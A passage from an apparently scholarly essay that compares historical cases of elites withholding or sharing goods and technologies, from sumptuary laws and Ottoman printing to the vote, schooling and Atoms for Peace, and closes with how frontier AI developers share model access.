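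The model also predicts that rising incomes will have a stronger effect where the elite takes a modest share of society's output. A rich enough elite can outspend everyone else, as the Medici could in Florence, so it has less to fear from merchants who wear silk.

The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. Desierto and Koyama first compared income and the number of laws across 50 combinations of country and century. At low incomes, an extra $100 per person went with 2 to 2.5 more laws per century, and at high incomes the relationship reversed. But when they compared each country only with itself, the estimates became too imprecise to rule out no relationship. Medieval income estimates are also rough, and many countries have none.

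A more convincing test uses over 300 laws from more than 40 Italian cities between 1100 and 1500. These cities lack income records, so Desierto and Koyama used outbreaks of plague instead, because plague killed workers and the survivors could demand higher wages. After the Black Death, outbreaks struck cities more or less at random, so cities that had one can be fairly compared with cities that did not. Each outbreak in the previous two decades raised the number of laws a city passed by about a fifth. The result holds without the years around the Black Death and without the cities that lost more than half their people.

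Plague could have led to these laws in another way, such as by making frightened governments stricter about morals. The prediction about rich elites also has mixed support. Plague led to more laws in cities that had established communes, where citizens shared public offices more widely, and had no visible effect in other cities. Comparisons between republics and other cities, and between cities with and without a despot, show the same pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Communes may also have written down rules that a despot could impose without a written law.

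The Italian data stop in 1500, before the sumptuary laws declined. In France, where income estimates cover five centuries, the number of laws rose and then fell as incomes grew. French officials had to search workshops more often, while buyers switched to luxuries that the law didn't cover. Cheap ready-made clothes made enforcement even harder. By the eighteenth century, an English servant could buy a gown for perhaps a week's wages. This fits the model, but the laws might also have declined because people stopped believing in fixed ranks.

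Enforcing these laws took elites continual effort, which is what we would expect if they wanted status. In 1427, Florence could not find enough citizens willing to serve on its enforcement board. In the German community of Wildberg, officials fined 110 of about 1,300 inhabitants within a year for wearing forbidden garments. Income was also a motive, since Venice probably earned a good deal from fines. Guilds may also have wanted to keep out foreign luxuries. But neither motive explains why the laws distinguished so carefully between ranks.

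Sumptuary laws show that elites will give up something to stay visibly ahead, but not that they would give up a fortune. A silk gown produces nothing, so an elite gave up little by keeping it from others. Commoners could also go on getting richer as long as they didn't dress like their superiors.

### Roman banquets

Between 182 and 18 BC, Roman lawmakers limited how many guests could attend a banquet and which foods the host could serve. *Luxury in ancient Rome* (Dari-Mattiacci and Plisecka, 2012) traces these laws to a split between political and economic power. Senators held political power, but as Rome expanded they lost some of their economic power to the equestrians, a rising class below them. Senators could therefore support limits on lavish dinners when they could no longer host the best ones themselves.

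The laws worked badly, and lawmakers had to keep repeating them. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Plisecka, the imbalance ended when the first emperor took the senators' political power as well.

Status is a less certain explanation for laws limiting dinners than for laws limiting clothes, because a good dinner can also win friends and votes. Dari-Mattiacci and Plisecka argue that electoral competition doesn't fully explain the scope and timing of the Roman laws, though it may explain part of them. In both Rome and the Italian cities, elites seem to have passed these kinds of laws when people below them were catching up. An elite with a large, secure lead may therefore be more willing to share than one whose lead is shrinking.

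### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

According to the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Muslims in the empire had no press of their own until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. If the story is true, the ban was one of the most damaging decisions in history to withhold a technology.

Ottoman sultans probably did not ban printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) treats the ban as a rumor and traces how it spread. According to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, scholars had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees, and neither banned anything. A 1588 decree protected European booksellers who sold Arabic books in the empire, and a 1727 decree allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

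The story of the Ottoman ban on printing goes back to 1584, when André Thevet, a French traveler who knew no Arabic, reported it without evidence. About a century later, Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any ban existed. The story survived because it let Europeans feel superior and helped nineteenth-century Ottoman historians argue that modern societies had to limit the influence of religion.

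Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, already had doubts about the edict of 1485, partly because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. They still infer that Muslims faced a severe restriction on printing. They cite the decree of 1727, which describes printing as a bride about to be unveiled, and the fact that before 1700 all printed books in Arabic script came from abroad.

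Neither reason is strong. Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika used the decree to promote his press, which would explain why the decree makes printing sound new. Imports would also have been the only source of books if nobody in the empire had wanted to print them. Coşgel and colleagues themselves mention that a press in Aleppo was printing Christian books in Arabic script in 1706, two decades before the supposed ban ended.

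Ottoman Muslims didn't print even though the technology was known in Istanbul, where Jewish immigrants had a press by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s. Coşgel and colleagues propose that the reason was how sultans raised taxes. Religious scholars told people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made people more willing to pay taxes. The scholars owed their authority to teaching in person, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

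In their model, a technology multiplies what people produce by *θ* and changes the share the ruler can collect. The ruler's revenue is proportional to

*θe*^(*γθ*)

where *γ* is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's legitimacy. Suppose free use of printing would double output. If it would cut the ruler's share by a quarter, revenue rises by half, and the ruler allows it. If it would cut the share by 55%, revenue falls by 10%, and the ruler does better by allowing only the uses that raise output by about a quarter. If it would cut the share by more than about 63%, any use at all lowers revenue, and the ruler bans printing. Like the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of blocking, this ruler doesn't care about status and may still prefer a poorer country.

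The sultans' adoption of guns supports this explanation. They learned about firearms in the 1380s and within a few decades began giving them to the Janissaries, their standing infantry. By the mid-sixteenth century, most Janissaries carried guns. The sultans therefore did not dislike new technology in general. Guns helped them conquer territory and collect taxes by force.

We know very little about the reasons Ottomans themselves gave. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an early European account in which Ottomans feared that printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures, and that public clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who call people to prayer. The worry about clocks is close to Coşgel and colleagues' theory, but the account was written by an outsider.

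Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing became acceptable once sultans depended less on religious scholars. Well-connected families had come to dominate the top religious posts, which damaged the scholars' reputation, and local notables had become another source of support for the sultan. Even then, Müteferrika's permission to print did not cover religious books.

Müteferrika then printed only 17 books, and others added 16 by the end of the century, which suggests that the restrictions had not been holding back much demand. The ban on printing Islamic books, which lasted until 1802, can't fully explain the low output, because when the industry took off in the 1830s, 218 of the 278 books that new presses printed in a decade were on other subjects. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, similarly treats Müteferrika's press as an accident in a society that wasn't ready for it.

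The delay in printing may still have done long-run harm. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* presents research that links it to lower education and skill in regions the Ottomans had ruled. But perhaps only 2–3% of the population could read even around 1800, so a sultan in 1500 had little reason to expect large gains from printing. If the sultans did withhold it, they were probably protecting their power rather than their status.

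People who feared only for their income were less successful at stopping the printing press. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by about 20 years.

### Railways in the Habsburg and Russian empires

Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application to build a railway. According to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of Habsburg railways, Francis saw the railway as a danger to absolutism and the monarchy. If so, he gave protecting his power as his reason, which is more believable than a claim about public safety because it is less flattering.

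The refusal was brief. Ferdinand I, who succeeded Francis in 1835, approved the line, and trains were running between Vienna and Brno in 1839. Rail would cut the journey from Vienna to Graz from 29 hours by post coach to nine.

Ferdinand's government gave people access to the railway but kept control over how they used it. At first, passengers had to collect a police permit the day before they traveled, get a stamp at their destination and hand the permit back on their return. Vienna's East Station had to be a low building so that guns in the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of fire to the city center during an uprising. These precautions make sense for a government that feared revolt, but they would not have helped an emperor who just disliked ordinary people traveling as fast as he did.

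Even Francis didn't reject every railway. The engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner started building a horse-drawn line in Austria in the 1820s, during Francis's reign. Gerstner later went to Russia and told Tsar Nicholas I that no country would gain more from railways than Russia (Russian Life, 2012). According to Gateway to Russia's *How the first railroad appeared in Russia*, Gerstner wanted to connect St. Petersburg with Moscow. Nicholas let him build less than 30 kilometers of track, from St. Petersburg to the tsars' summer residence and the nearby town of Pavlovsk. The line opened in 1837.

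A short railway to a palace was a cheap way to find out whether trains worked in Russia, though it also looks like a luxury that the elite kept for itself. Many powerful Russians doubted that trains would work there. *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia*, a web history that draws on the historian Richard Haywood, names the finance minister, Count Kankrin, and the head of transport, Count Toll, as leading opponents. Kankrin thought railways would do little for people's welfare. Kolpakov, in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, found that opponents objected to the huge investment and questioned whether railways were efficient.

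These were reasonable doubts in a poor and enormous country. *Russian Railways and Economic Development* (Munro 2013) lists vast distances and serfdom among the obstacles to Russia's development. Nicholas ordered the line to Moscow in 1842 even though leading ministers opposed it, and it opened in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation, that rulers held back railways because they feared revolution, fits Francis much better than Nicholas. Russia's delay may have come less from any of the four motives than from honest uncertainty about an expensive new technology.

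The harm from these delays is easy to exaggerate. Acemoglu and Robinson report industrialization per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |

Austria-Hungary and Russia fell far behind Germany, but mostly after 1860, by which time both had been running trains for more than 20 years. Austria-Hungary ended up ahead of Italy. Early resistance to railways can't explain most of this, though it may have been part of a wider hostility to industry that did more damage.

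### Laws against teaching enslaved people to read

In the American South, slaveholders and the legislatures they dominated withheld literacy from enslaved people. In 1740, a year after the slave uprising known as the Stono Rebellion, South Carolina set a fine for anyone who taught an enslaved person to write, but it did not forbid teaching them to read. Many owners approved of enslaved people reading the Bible, but those who could write could forge the passes they needed to travel.

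Legislatures became stricter when reading began to look dangerous too. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an appeal that urged enslaved people to resist, and copies soon reached southern ports. Georgia, Louisiana and North Carolina responded with laws against teaching enslaved people to read. In 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who could read, led a revolt in Virginia. Alabama passed a similar law the next year, and South Carolina extended its ban to reading in 1834. Some slave states, such as Kentucky, never passed a ban.

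In 1830, North Carolina banned teaching enslaved people to read and write because, according to the law, it tended to produce "insurrection and rebellion". The law exempted arithmetic, which made a worker more useful to an owner but was no help in reading a pamphlet or forging a pass. The exemption suggests that lawmakers wanted to keep as much of the economic benefit as they could without the political risk.

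The law also applied to slaveholders. An owner might profit from an enslaved clerk who could read, but every slaveholder in the area would share the risk of a revolt. Some owners would have shared literacy on their own, and the elite passed a law to stop them. In Tyssedal's Stag Hunt, by contrast, elites fail to share because each member wants to be ahead of the others.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, described in his 1845 autobiography how Hugh Auld stopped his wife from teaching Douglass to read. Auld warned that reading would make Douglass unmanageable and worthless to his master. This warning concerned both power and income, which were almost impossible to separate under slavery because owners got their income by controlling people.

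Status probably mattered too. Alabama's law applied to free Black people as well as enslaved ones, but left poor white people free to learn. Lawmakers may have feared that free Black people would tell enslaved people what they read. But the law also preserved a racial ranking that put the poorest white person above any Black person, which may have helped win support from white people who owned no slaves. The timing is the main evidence that power mattered more than status. The ranking was much the same in 1825 as in 1830, but by 1830 slaveholders had a new reason to fear what enslaved people might read.

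These laws ended because the slaveholders lost a war, not because they decided to share. Historians estimate that 5% to 10% of enslaved people could read by 1860. About 80% of Black Americans were illiterate in 1870, but only about 30% were by 1910, even though Black schools received far less money than white ones. Ottoman printing, by contrast, spread slowly after 1727. Freed people took up reading so quickly that slavery and its laws must have been holding back a great deal of demand. The laws mostly harmed the people who were forbidden to learn, and slaveholders could ignore that harm.

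### Status, income or power?

The table gives the most likely main motive in each case.

| What the elite withheld | From whom | What the elite gave up | Most likely main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine clothes | People of lower rank | The cost of enforcement | Status |
| Lavish banquets | Rich people outside the senatorial class | Some of its own banquets | Status, perhaps with power |
| Printing in Arabic script | Muslim subjects | Tax on a modest rise in output | Power, if the sultans withheld it at all |
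| Habsburg railways | Investors and travelers | A few years of faster transport | Power |
| Russian railways | Investors and travelers | A few years of faster transport | Doubt about the cost and benefits |
| Reading and writing | Enslaved people and some free Black people | More skilled workers | Power, mixed with income and status |

Status is the best explanation for withholding only in the cases of clothes and banquets, which don't make anyone more productive. Elites may withhold for status only when they lose little by doing so, as in the laboratory games where people gave up a lead once keeping it cost them money. Alternatively, powerful technologies may threaten an elite's position so often that we rarely see what elites would do for status alone.

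To tell these explanations apart, we would need a productive technology that could not endanger the elite. Habsburg railways came fairly close once the police controlled who traveled. The government then let them spread, even though they gave ordinary people a way of traveling that only the rich could have come close to before. The lines were named after emperors, an empress and a crown prince, so the dynasty also got some credit. This is only one case, but it suggests that a status-seeking elite may share a technology if the elite feels safe and can put its name on the technology.

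Income is not the best explanation in any of these cases. That may partly reflect how historians choose cases, because a guild or company that protects its profits is too ordinary to attract much attention.

All of this evidence is skewed toward refusals, because an emperor who refuses a railway makes a better story than one who permits it. The remembered cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often elites withhold. Even the large collection of sumptuary laws leaves out every occasion when an elite considered a law and decided against it. A good story can also spread on weak evidence, as when historians repeated the story of the supposed Ottoman ban for centuries on the word of one unreliable traveler.

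Motives are also hard to prove. No sultan left a statement about why Muslims did not print, and a ruler protecting his power might have acted just like one who enjoyed being above everyone else. A fairer test would list every important technology that reached an elite in a given period, whether or not the elite resisted it, and record what the elite did. Coşgel and colleagues did this on a very small scale when they compared the printing press with guns, to which the same rulers responded in opposite ways.

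## Historical cases in which elites shared

The Ottoman sultans gave guns to their infantry because well-armed soldiers made the sultans stronger. Other elites have also shared powerful things because they expected something in return, such as safety, better workers, a good reputation or more customers. In each of the five cases below, the elite kept part of what it had or most of the control over it.

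### The vote

An elite that cares about status or power should be very unwilling to extend the vote, because doing so gives other people a share of control. Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. A century later, most Western countries let all adult men vote, and in Britain the old elite itself had passed the laws that allowed this.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Western elites gave more people the vote to avoid revolution. Under this account, the poor would have had little reason to trust a promise of money instead, because elites could have broken it once the threat of revolution passed.

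Suppose nine people in ten are poor and earn 10 a year each, while members of the elite earn 110 each, so the average is 20. The highest workable tax is 50%, because people would hide their work from a higher one. If the government taxes everyone at that rate and divides the revenue equally, a poor person ends up with 15 and a member of the elite with 65. A revolution would destroy nearly half the economy and leave the elite with nothing, but each poor person would have 12.

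The poor can organize a revolt only in some years, such as during a slump. In those years the elite can offer to pay the tax, but everyone knows it will stop paying once the danger has passed. If the danger returns every other year on average, the offer is worth about 12.6 a year to a poor person, who accepts it. If it returns once in fifty years, the offer is worth only about 10.3, and the poor revolt. (These figures assume that people value next year's income 5% less than this year's.) The elite can then prevent a revolt only by giving the poor the vote, because poor voters will keep the tax in place even when there is no threat of revolt.

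The model oddly implies that a constantly dangerous movement is less likely to win the vote than an occasionally dangerous one. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Germany's rulers introduced social insurance and kept power away from parliament until 1919, while Britain and France, where workers were less organized, extended the vote.

British politicians talked about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". But he was trying to persuade nervous landowners, so the remark is weak evidence of his motive.

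The riots that preceded the reform are better evidence. Farm laborers rioted across the English countryside in 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further toward pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election, which was effectively a referendum on reform. By their lowest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains. Those gains mattered because the previous parliament had backed the bill by a single vote.

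But the 1832 act did not give the vote to the laborers who rioted. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were people with property. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, elites give the vote to the people who threaten them. Perhaps the elite wanted to win over the middle classes before they could lead a revolt of the poor.

Later reforms were also less generous than they looked. The Conservatives' 1867 act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where landowners had more influence. Until 1872, Britons voted in public, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted.

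Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show how most members of an elite could want a wider electorate even if nobody threatened them. Suppose 100 citizens have 1 unit of money each, and only 50 of them can vote. The government can spend all the money on clean water, which is worth 3 to every citizen, or give it to individual voters. With 100 units, a politician can promise slightly more than 3 each to 33 people. When 50 people vote, those 33 are a majority, so handouts win the election and the other 17 voters get nothing. When all 100 vote, 33 votes are too few to win, so politicians have to offer clean water. The 33 favored members of the elite lose almost nothing, and the other 17 gain 3 each.

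In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, some members of the elite lose, but a majority can still gain if public goods are valuable enough. Public goods were very valuable in British cities in the 1830s. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera, which spread from poor districts to rich ones, killed 32,000 people in 1831–1832.

British public spending fits this explanation fairly well. Local governments' share rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

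These figures are hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that extending the vote leads to redistribution. They point out that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and that Britain introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. But these programs came about 40 years after working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency. People ready to revolt over their poverty would probably not have waited so long.

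The elite's relative position got worse. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, on a scale where 0 means everyone earns the same and 1 means one person earns everything. Most of the new social programs came later, so they can't have caused this fall.

In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Aidt and Jensen tested the revolution theory on data from 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. Elites' fear of revolution can't be measured directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these frighten elites at home and encourage their opponents. Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of men who could vote by about 2 percentage points in the short run and the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75%. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution and weaker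 in more unequal ones, where the rich had more to fear from poor voters.

Revolutions might also have spread democratic ideas, which could have persuaded elites without frightening them. Aidt and Jensen tested this by counting influential liberal writers from each country, and the result held. They estimate that unmeasured causes would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to fully account for the result. The size of a country's urban population, a rough stand-in for its need for public goods, had little clear effect. This isn't a fair test of Lizzeri and Persico's theory, though, because riots also start more easily in crowded cities.

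Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide statistical study, also found that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. Women seem to have gained the vote because of electoral calculations instead. Men who already had the vote could therefore share it even when they didn't fear a revolution, perhaps because women's votes didn't threaten to transfer wealth from rich to poor.

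Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, doubts that most rulers chose to share power. Treisman examined 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015 and assessed how well various theories fitted each one. Depending on the definition of democracy, 22–39% fitted at least one theory in which rulers share power deliberately, and only 1–2% fitted Lizzeri and Persico's. Rulers' mistakes contributed to 67–85%. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, for example, held a referendum believing he would win.

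Mistakes are easy to find in this sample because it contains only cases in which rulers ended up sharing or losing power. Treisman also counts as mistakes decisions that made sense given what the ruler knew but turned out badly. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that an elite wanted everything that followed from its concessions.

Overall, fear of revolution better explains when European elites extended the vote than whom they included. Better public spending may have made the concession easier to accept, especially for the urban rich.

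### Schooling

In 1870, only 40% of British ten-year-olds were in school. By 1900, nearly all were, and the state had made elementary schooling free. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the extension of the vote. Galor and Moav argue in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that industrialists had their own reason to want educated workers.

In their model, machines and skills complement each other, so the owners of machines earn more when workers can read instructions and do calculations. A single factory owner has little reason to pay for workers' schooling, because educated workers can leave for a competitor. But owners as a group can gain by supporting tax-funded schools.

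*Inequality in Landownership* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2009) argues that landowners had reason to oppose education because it made people much more productive in factories than in fields, and so drew workers off the land.

Suppose schools cost each rich person 5 in tax. A factory owner earns 8 more from a skilled workforce, for a net gain of 3. A landowner earns 1 more from better farmhands but loses 4 as others leave, for a net loss of 8. Frieden and Silve draw the same distinction between innovations that complement an elite's property and those that compete with it.

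Galor and Moav argue that mass education eventually dissolved the division between capitalists and workers, so industrialists who supported schools were helping to narrow their own lead. Suppose schooling raises a factory owner's income from 100 to 103 and doubles a worker's from 10 to 20. On the ratio measure, the owner should oppose schooling at any status weight above about 0.04. If industrialists expected schooling to narrow their lead and supported it anyway, they cared very little about that lead. But schooling took decades to change the class structure, so they may not have foreseen this.

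Galor and Moav's evidence includes the votes of British members of parliament on the Education Act of 1902. Members from counties whose industries relied more on skilled labor were more likely to support it. This fits their theory, but most men could vote by then, and workers in those counties may have wanted schools for their children as much as employers did.

The evidence on landowners comes from the United States in the early twentieth century, where states with more concentrated landownership spent less on education. Many of those states were in the South, where white politicians had other reasons to neglect Black children's schools. Galor, Moav and Vollrath try to separate the effect of landownership from those other reasons by comparing changes in landownership with changes in spending within each state.

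Rulers have also promoted schooling without needing factory workers. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, long before it had much industry or a mass electorate. Its rulers hoped schools would produce loyal and disciplined subjects, and they controlled what the teachers taught. An elite worried about its power may therefore share education if it can choose the lessons. For industrialists, owning the factories was more valuable than controlling the curriculum, because educated workers still had to work for a factory owner.

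### Cornish steam engines

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in southwest England, flooded constantly, so their owners used steam engines to pump out the water. Coal had to come by sea, which made fuel expensive. Until 1800, James Watt's patent gave him and his partner, Matthew Boulton, control over the best engines. They charged each mine a third of what it saved on fuel, so a mine that cut its coal bill from £300 to £150 owed them £50. They also used the patent against engineers who tried to sell improved designs.

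After the patent expired, Cornish engineers took out few patents and shared their designs instead. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which described the engines at work in the county and named the engineers responsible. It also gave each engine's "duty", the weight of water it could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how engineers used these reports to copy and improve one another's designs. The engines' average duty roughly tripled over the next three decades.

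Engineers who published good results gained a reputation that brought them work at other mines. Investors gained too, because many held shares in several mines, so an improvement at one soon helped the others. The mines also sold their metal in a market too large for any one of them to affect the price. A mine therefore lost almost nothing by helping its neighbor pump more cheaply, whereas a cotton mill that helped a rival cut its costs might have lost customers.

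Status probably encouraged sharing here. The *Reporter* worked like a league table, and an engineer could come top only by letting everyone see how the engine performed. Engineers who cared about rank had a reason to reveal their designs, because rank depended on what they had achieved, and rivals who copied an engine could not take away the credit for building it first.

We can't easily tell how much engineers cared about standing for its own sake, because standing also brought income. They may also have had little choice about publishing, since the mines paid for the engines and wanted the figures published. If engineers who had retired or had all the work they could handle still competed for the top of the table, they probably valued standing for its own sake.

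The engineers shared their designs, but they kept the practical skill that made them worth hiring. The investors and landowners kept the income from the ore, and the miners got no share of the savings on coal.

### Atoms for Peace

In 1946, the US Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear technology with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb. By 1953, both Britain and the Soviet Union had tested their own bombs. That December, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, in a program later called Atoms for Peace.

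Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and agreements with dozens of countries followed. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel, trained foreign scientists, and released many secret papers. Recipients promised to use what they received only for peaceful purposes and to allow inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later took over much of the inspecting.

The United States gained influence over countries that might otherwise have turned to the Soviet Union, which was also offering reactors. It hoped to create customers for American companies and to improve the reputation of a technology that most people knew from Hiroshima. It also learned from inspections what other countries were doing with nuclear material. The United States had already lost its monopoly, so, as in Snidal's model of many rivals, refusing to share would have protected much less than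 it had in 1946.

The US government kept its weapon designs secret, along with its methods for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. Countries with American reactors therefore depended on the United States for fuel, which it could later withhold.

Power and safety are difficult to separate as motives for withholding nuclear secrets, because a bomb in another country's hands would have both weakened the United States and made an accident or a war more likely. In 1958, Congress changed the law to let the government share weapons secrets, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In practice this meant Britain, which had just tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain was no more trustworthy than it had been in 1946, but withholding secrets from it now achieved much less. This suggests that fear of British carelessness was not the main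 reason for the original ban, though Congress may have wanted to avoid helping any new country get the bomb.

The conditions on civil technology did not always hold. In the 1950s, Canada built a research reactor for India and the United States supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use them peacefully. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from that reactor. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules. A state that shares a technology that has both peaceful and military uses can limit the danger by holding back the most sensitive parts, but it can't be sure what the recipient will learn from the rest.

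### Consumer technologies

Companies sold phones, radios and refrigerators widely because they could earn more from many customers than from a few. Most people who have these products did not have to threaten or impress anybody to get them.

A carmaker would earn $500,000 by selling 1,000 luxury cars at a profit of $500 each, but $50 million by selling a million cheap cars at a profit of $50 each. Henry Ford took roughly the second approach. The Model T cost about $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s. His customers got cars, and he kept the company and became one of the richest people in the world. An elite can therefore give up exclusive use of a technology and still increase its lead in wealth.

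Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured how quickly 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner. After a technology arrives in a country, it can take decades to reach most people there. Even in the United States, the telephone took about 70 years to reach half of all households. Radio took about ten years from the start of regular broadcasting.

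Some of the delay comes from resistance. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, studied 20 technologies in 23 countries. They found that political institutions that make lobbying harder affect a technology's spread most when it threatens a close predecessor, as expected if the owners of the old technology lobby against the new one. The groups that slow a technology down therefore seem to be protecting their income from an older one more than a lead in using the new one.

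People who expect new technologies to spread often ask for an example of a powerful one that stayed with the rich for decades even though others wanted it and companies could have made it cheap. Clear examples are hard to find. Private jets have stayed exclusive, but a jet that carries four people will always cost far more per passenger than one that carries 200.

In vitro fertilization is a better candidate. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, and a single attempt in the United States still costs well over $10,000, which many insurance plans don't cover. Each patient needs skilled staff and special equipment, so the treatment doesn't get much cheaper as more people use it. Nobody has a strong commercial reason to make it cheap, though the rich are not keeping it from anyone. In countries where the state pays, people on ordinary incomes can have it.

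The closest example may be the Medallion Fund's method of trading with mathematical models. The fund stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the money of its existing ones. Since then it has been almost entirely for employees of its owner, Renaissance Technologies, and it has earned extraordinary returns for decades. A trading method is a positional good, so the fund's managers, unlike Ford, had a financial reason to exclude others.

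### Why these elites shared

The table shows how much each of four conditions seems to have contributed to sharing.

| | Threat | Need for skilled people | Reputation | Profit from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | strong | weak | weak | none |
| Schooling | some | strong | weak | none |
| Cornish engines | none | some | strong | weak |
| Atoms for Peace | some, from a rival supplier | weak | strong | hoped for |
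| Consumer technologies | some, from competitors | weak | some | strong |

None of these conditions is permanent. A threat works only while the people outside the elite can do damage. Industrialists supported schools because they needed workers, so future elites may have less reason to share if AI removes that need. Reputation encourages sharing only while the elite values its audience's opinion. Profit from scale depends on customers with money to spend, and it disappears if the technology is a positional good.

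An elite may also gain from other people's investment, as Acemoglu argues about rulers who lose the power to seize property. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) notes that for much of history only economic elites had secure property rights, and links the spread of these rights to the investment they make possible.

Elites mostly shared access but kept control. They did extend the vote, which is a form of control, but in small steps that left the old elite with an upper chamber and a great deal of influence. Like the technology founders' political views, this pattern fits a desire for either status or power, so we can't tell from it which the elites wanted.

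The cases suggest that a desire for status seldom stopped elites from sharing when they stood to gain a lot. British industrialists accepted educated workers, and carmakers put ordinary people on the same roads as the rich. But Ford was one seller in a competitive market, where a single seller who prefers income to status can spread a technology even if every other owner would rather keep it exclusive. The spread of consumer technologies is therefore weak evidence of how a single elite with no competitors would behave.

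### Technologies that stayed secret

People remember the technologies that spread, which makes sharing look more common than it was. Comin and Hobijn could measure only technologies that became important enough for governments and companies to collect data on. Evidence from modern homes has the same bias, because it includes only inventions that reached them.

A powerful technology can nearly disappear from the historical record, as the obstetric forceps did. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in seventeenth-century England, used forceps to deliver babies who might otherwise have died. They attended queens and wealthy families and kept the instrument secret for about a century. One of them tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670, which suggests that the family was protecting its income. Other practitioners published descriptions of forceps only in the 1730s. In 1813, somebody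 found a set of the family's instruments under the floor of a house in Essex.

Thousands of mothers and babies may have died because the Chamberlens did not share their forceps. We know about this case because the secret eventually came out and forceps became common. If the family had died out in 1650 without teaching anyone, historians would have no reason to suspect that their instrument had existed, and for the same reason nobody can count the secrets that other elites kept successfully.

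Patent records offer a partial remedy, because they list inventions before anyone knows which will spread. A historian could draw a random sample of old patents, find the ones that would have been useful to many people, and check how long the rich had them first. The sample would still leave out secret inventions like the Chamberlens' forceps, because patenting them would have meant disclosing them.

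## What AI developers have shared and what they have kept

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have so far let almost anyone use their models, but few people outside the companies share in the wealth or have a say in what happens next. Henry Ford did much the same when he sold cars to millions of people and kept ownership of his company. In 2026 the leading developers were Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Meta, which owns Facebook, was trying to catch up.

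These companies explain their decisions in public, but customers, investors and regulators are listening, so the explanations tend to be flattering.

### Who can use the models

In the essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises free AI to billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a "compute budget" for everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) later set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

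Two people with access to AI can still have very different amounts of it. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) consider three differences in access to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves: whether someone has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect companies to offer basic agents cheaply to win customers.

Even when a model is public, its price can leave a wide gap in how much people are able to use it. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its best public model. A token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens therefore cost $20. Many people could pay for one such job, but a company running a thousand a day would spend $20,000 a day.

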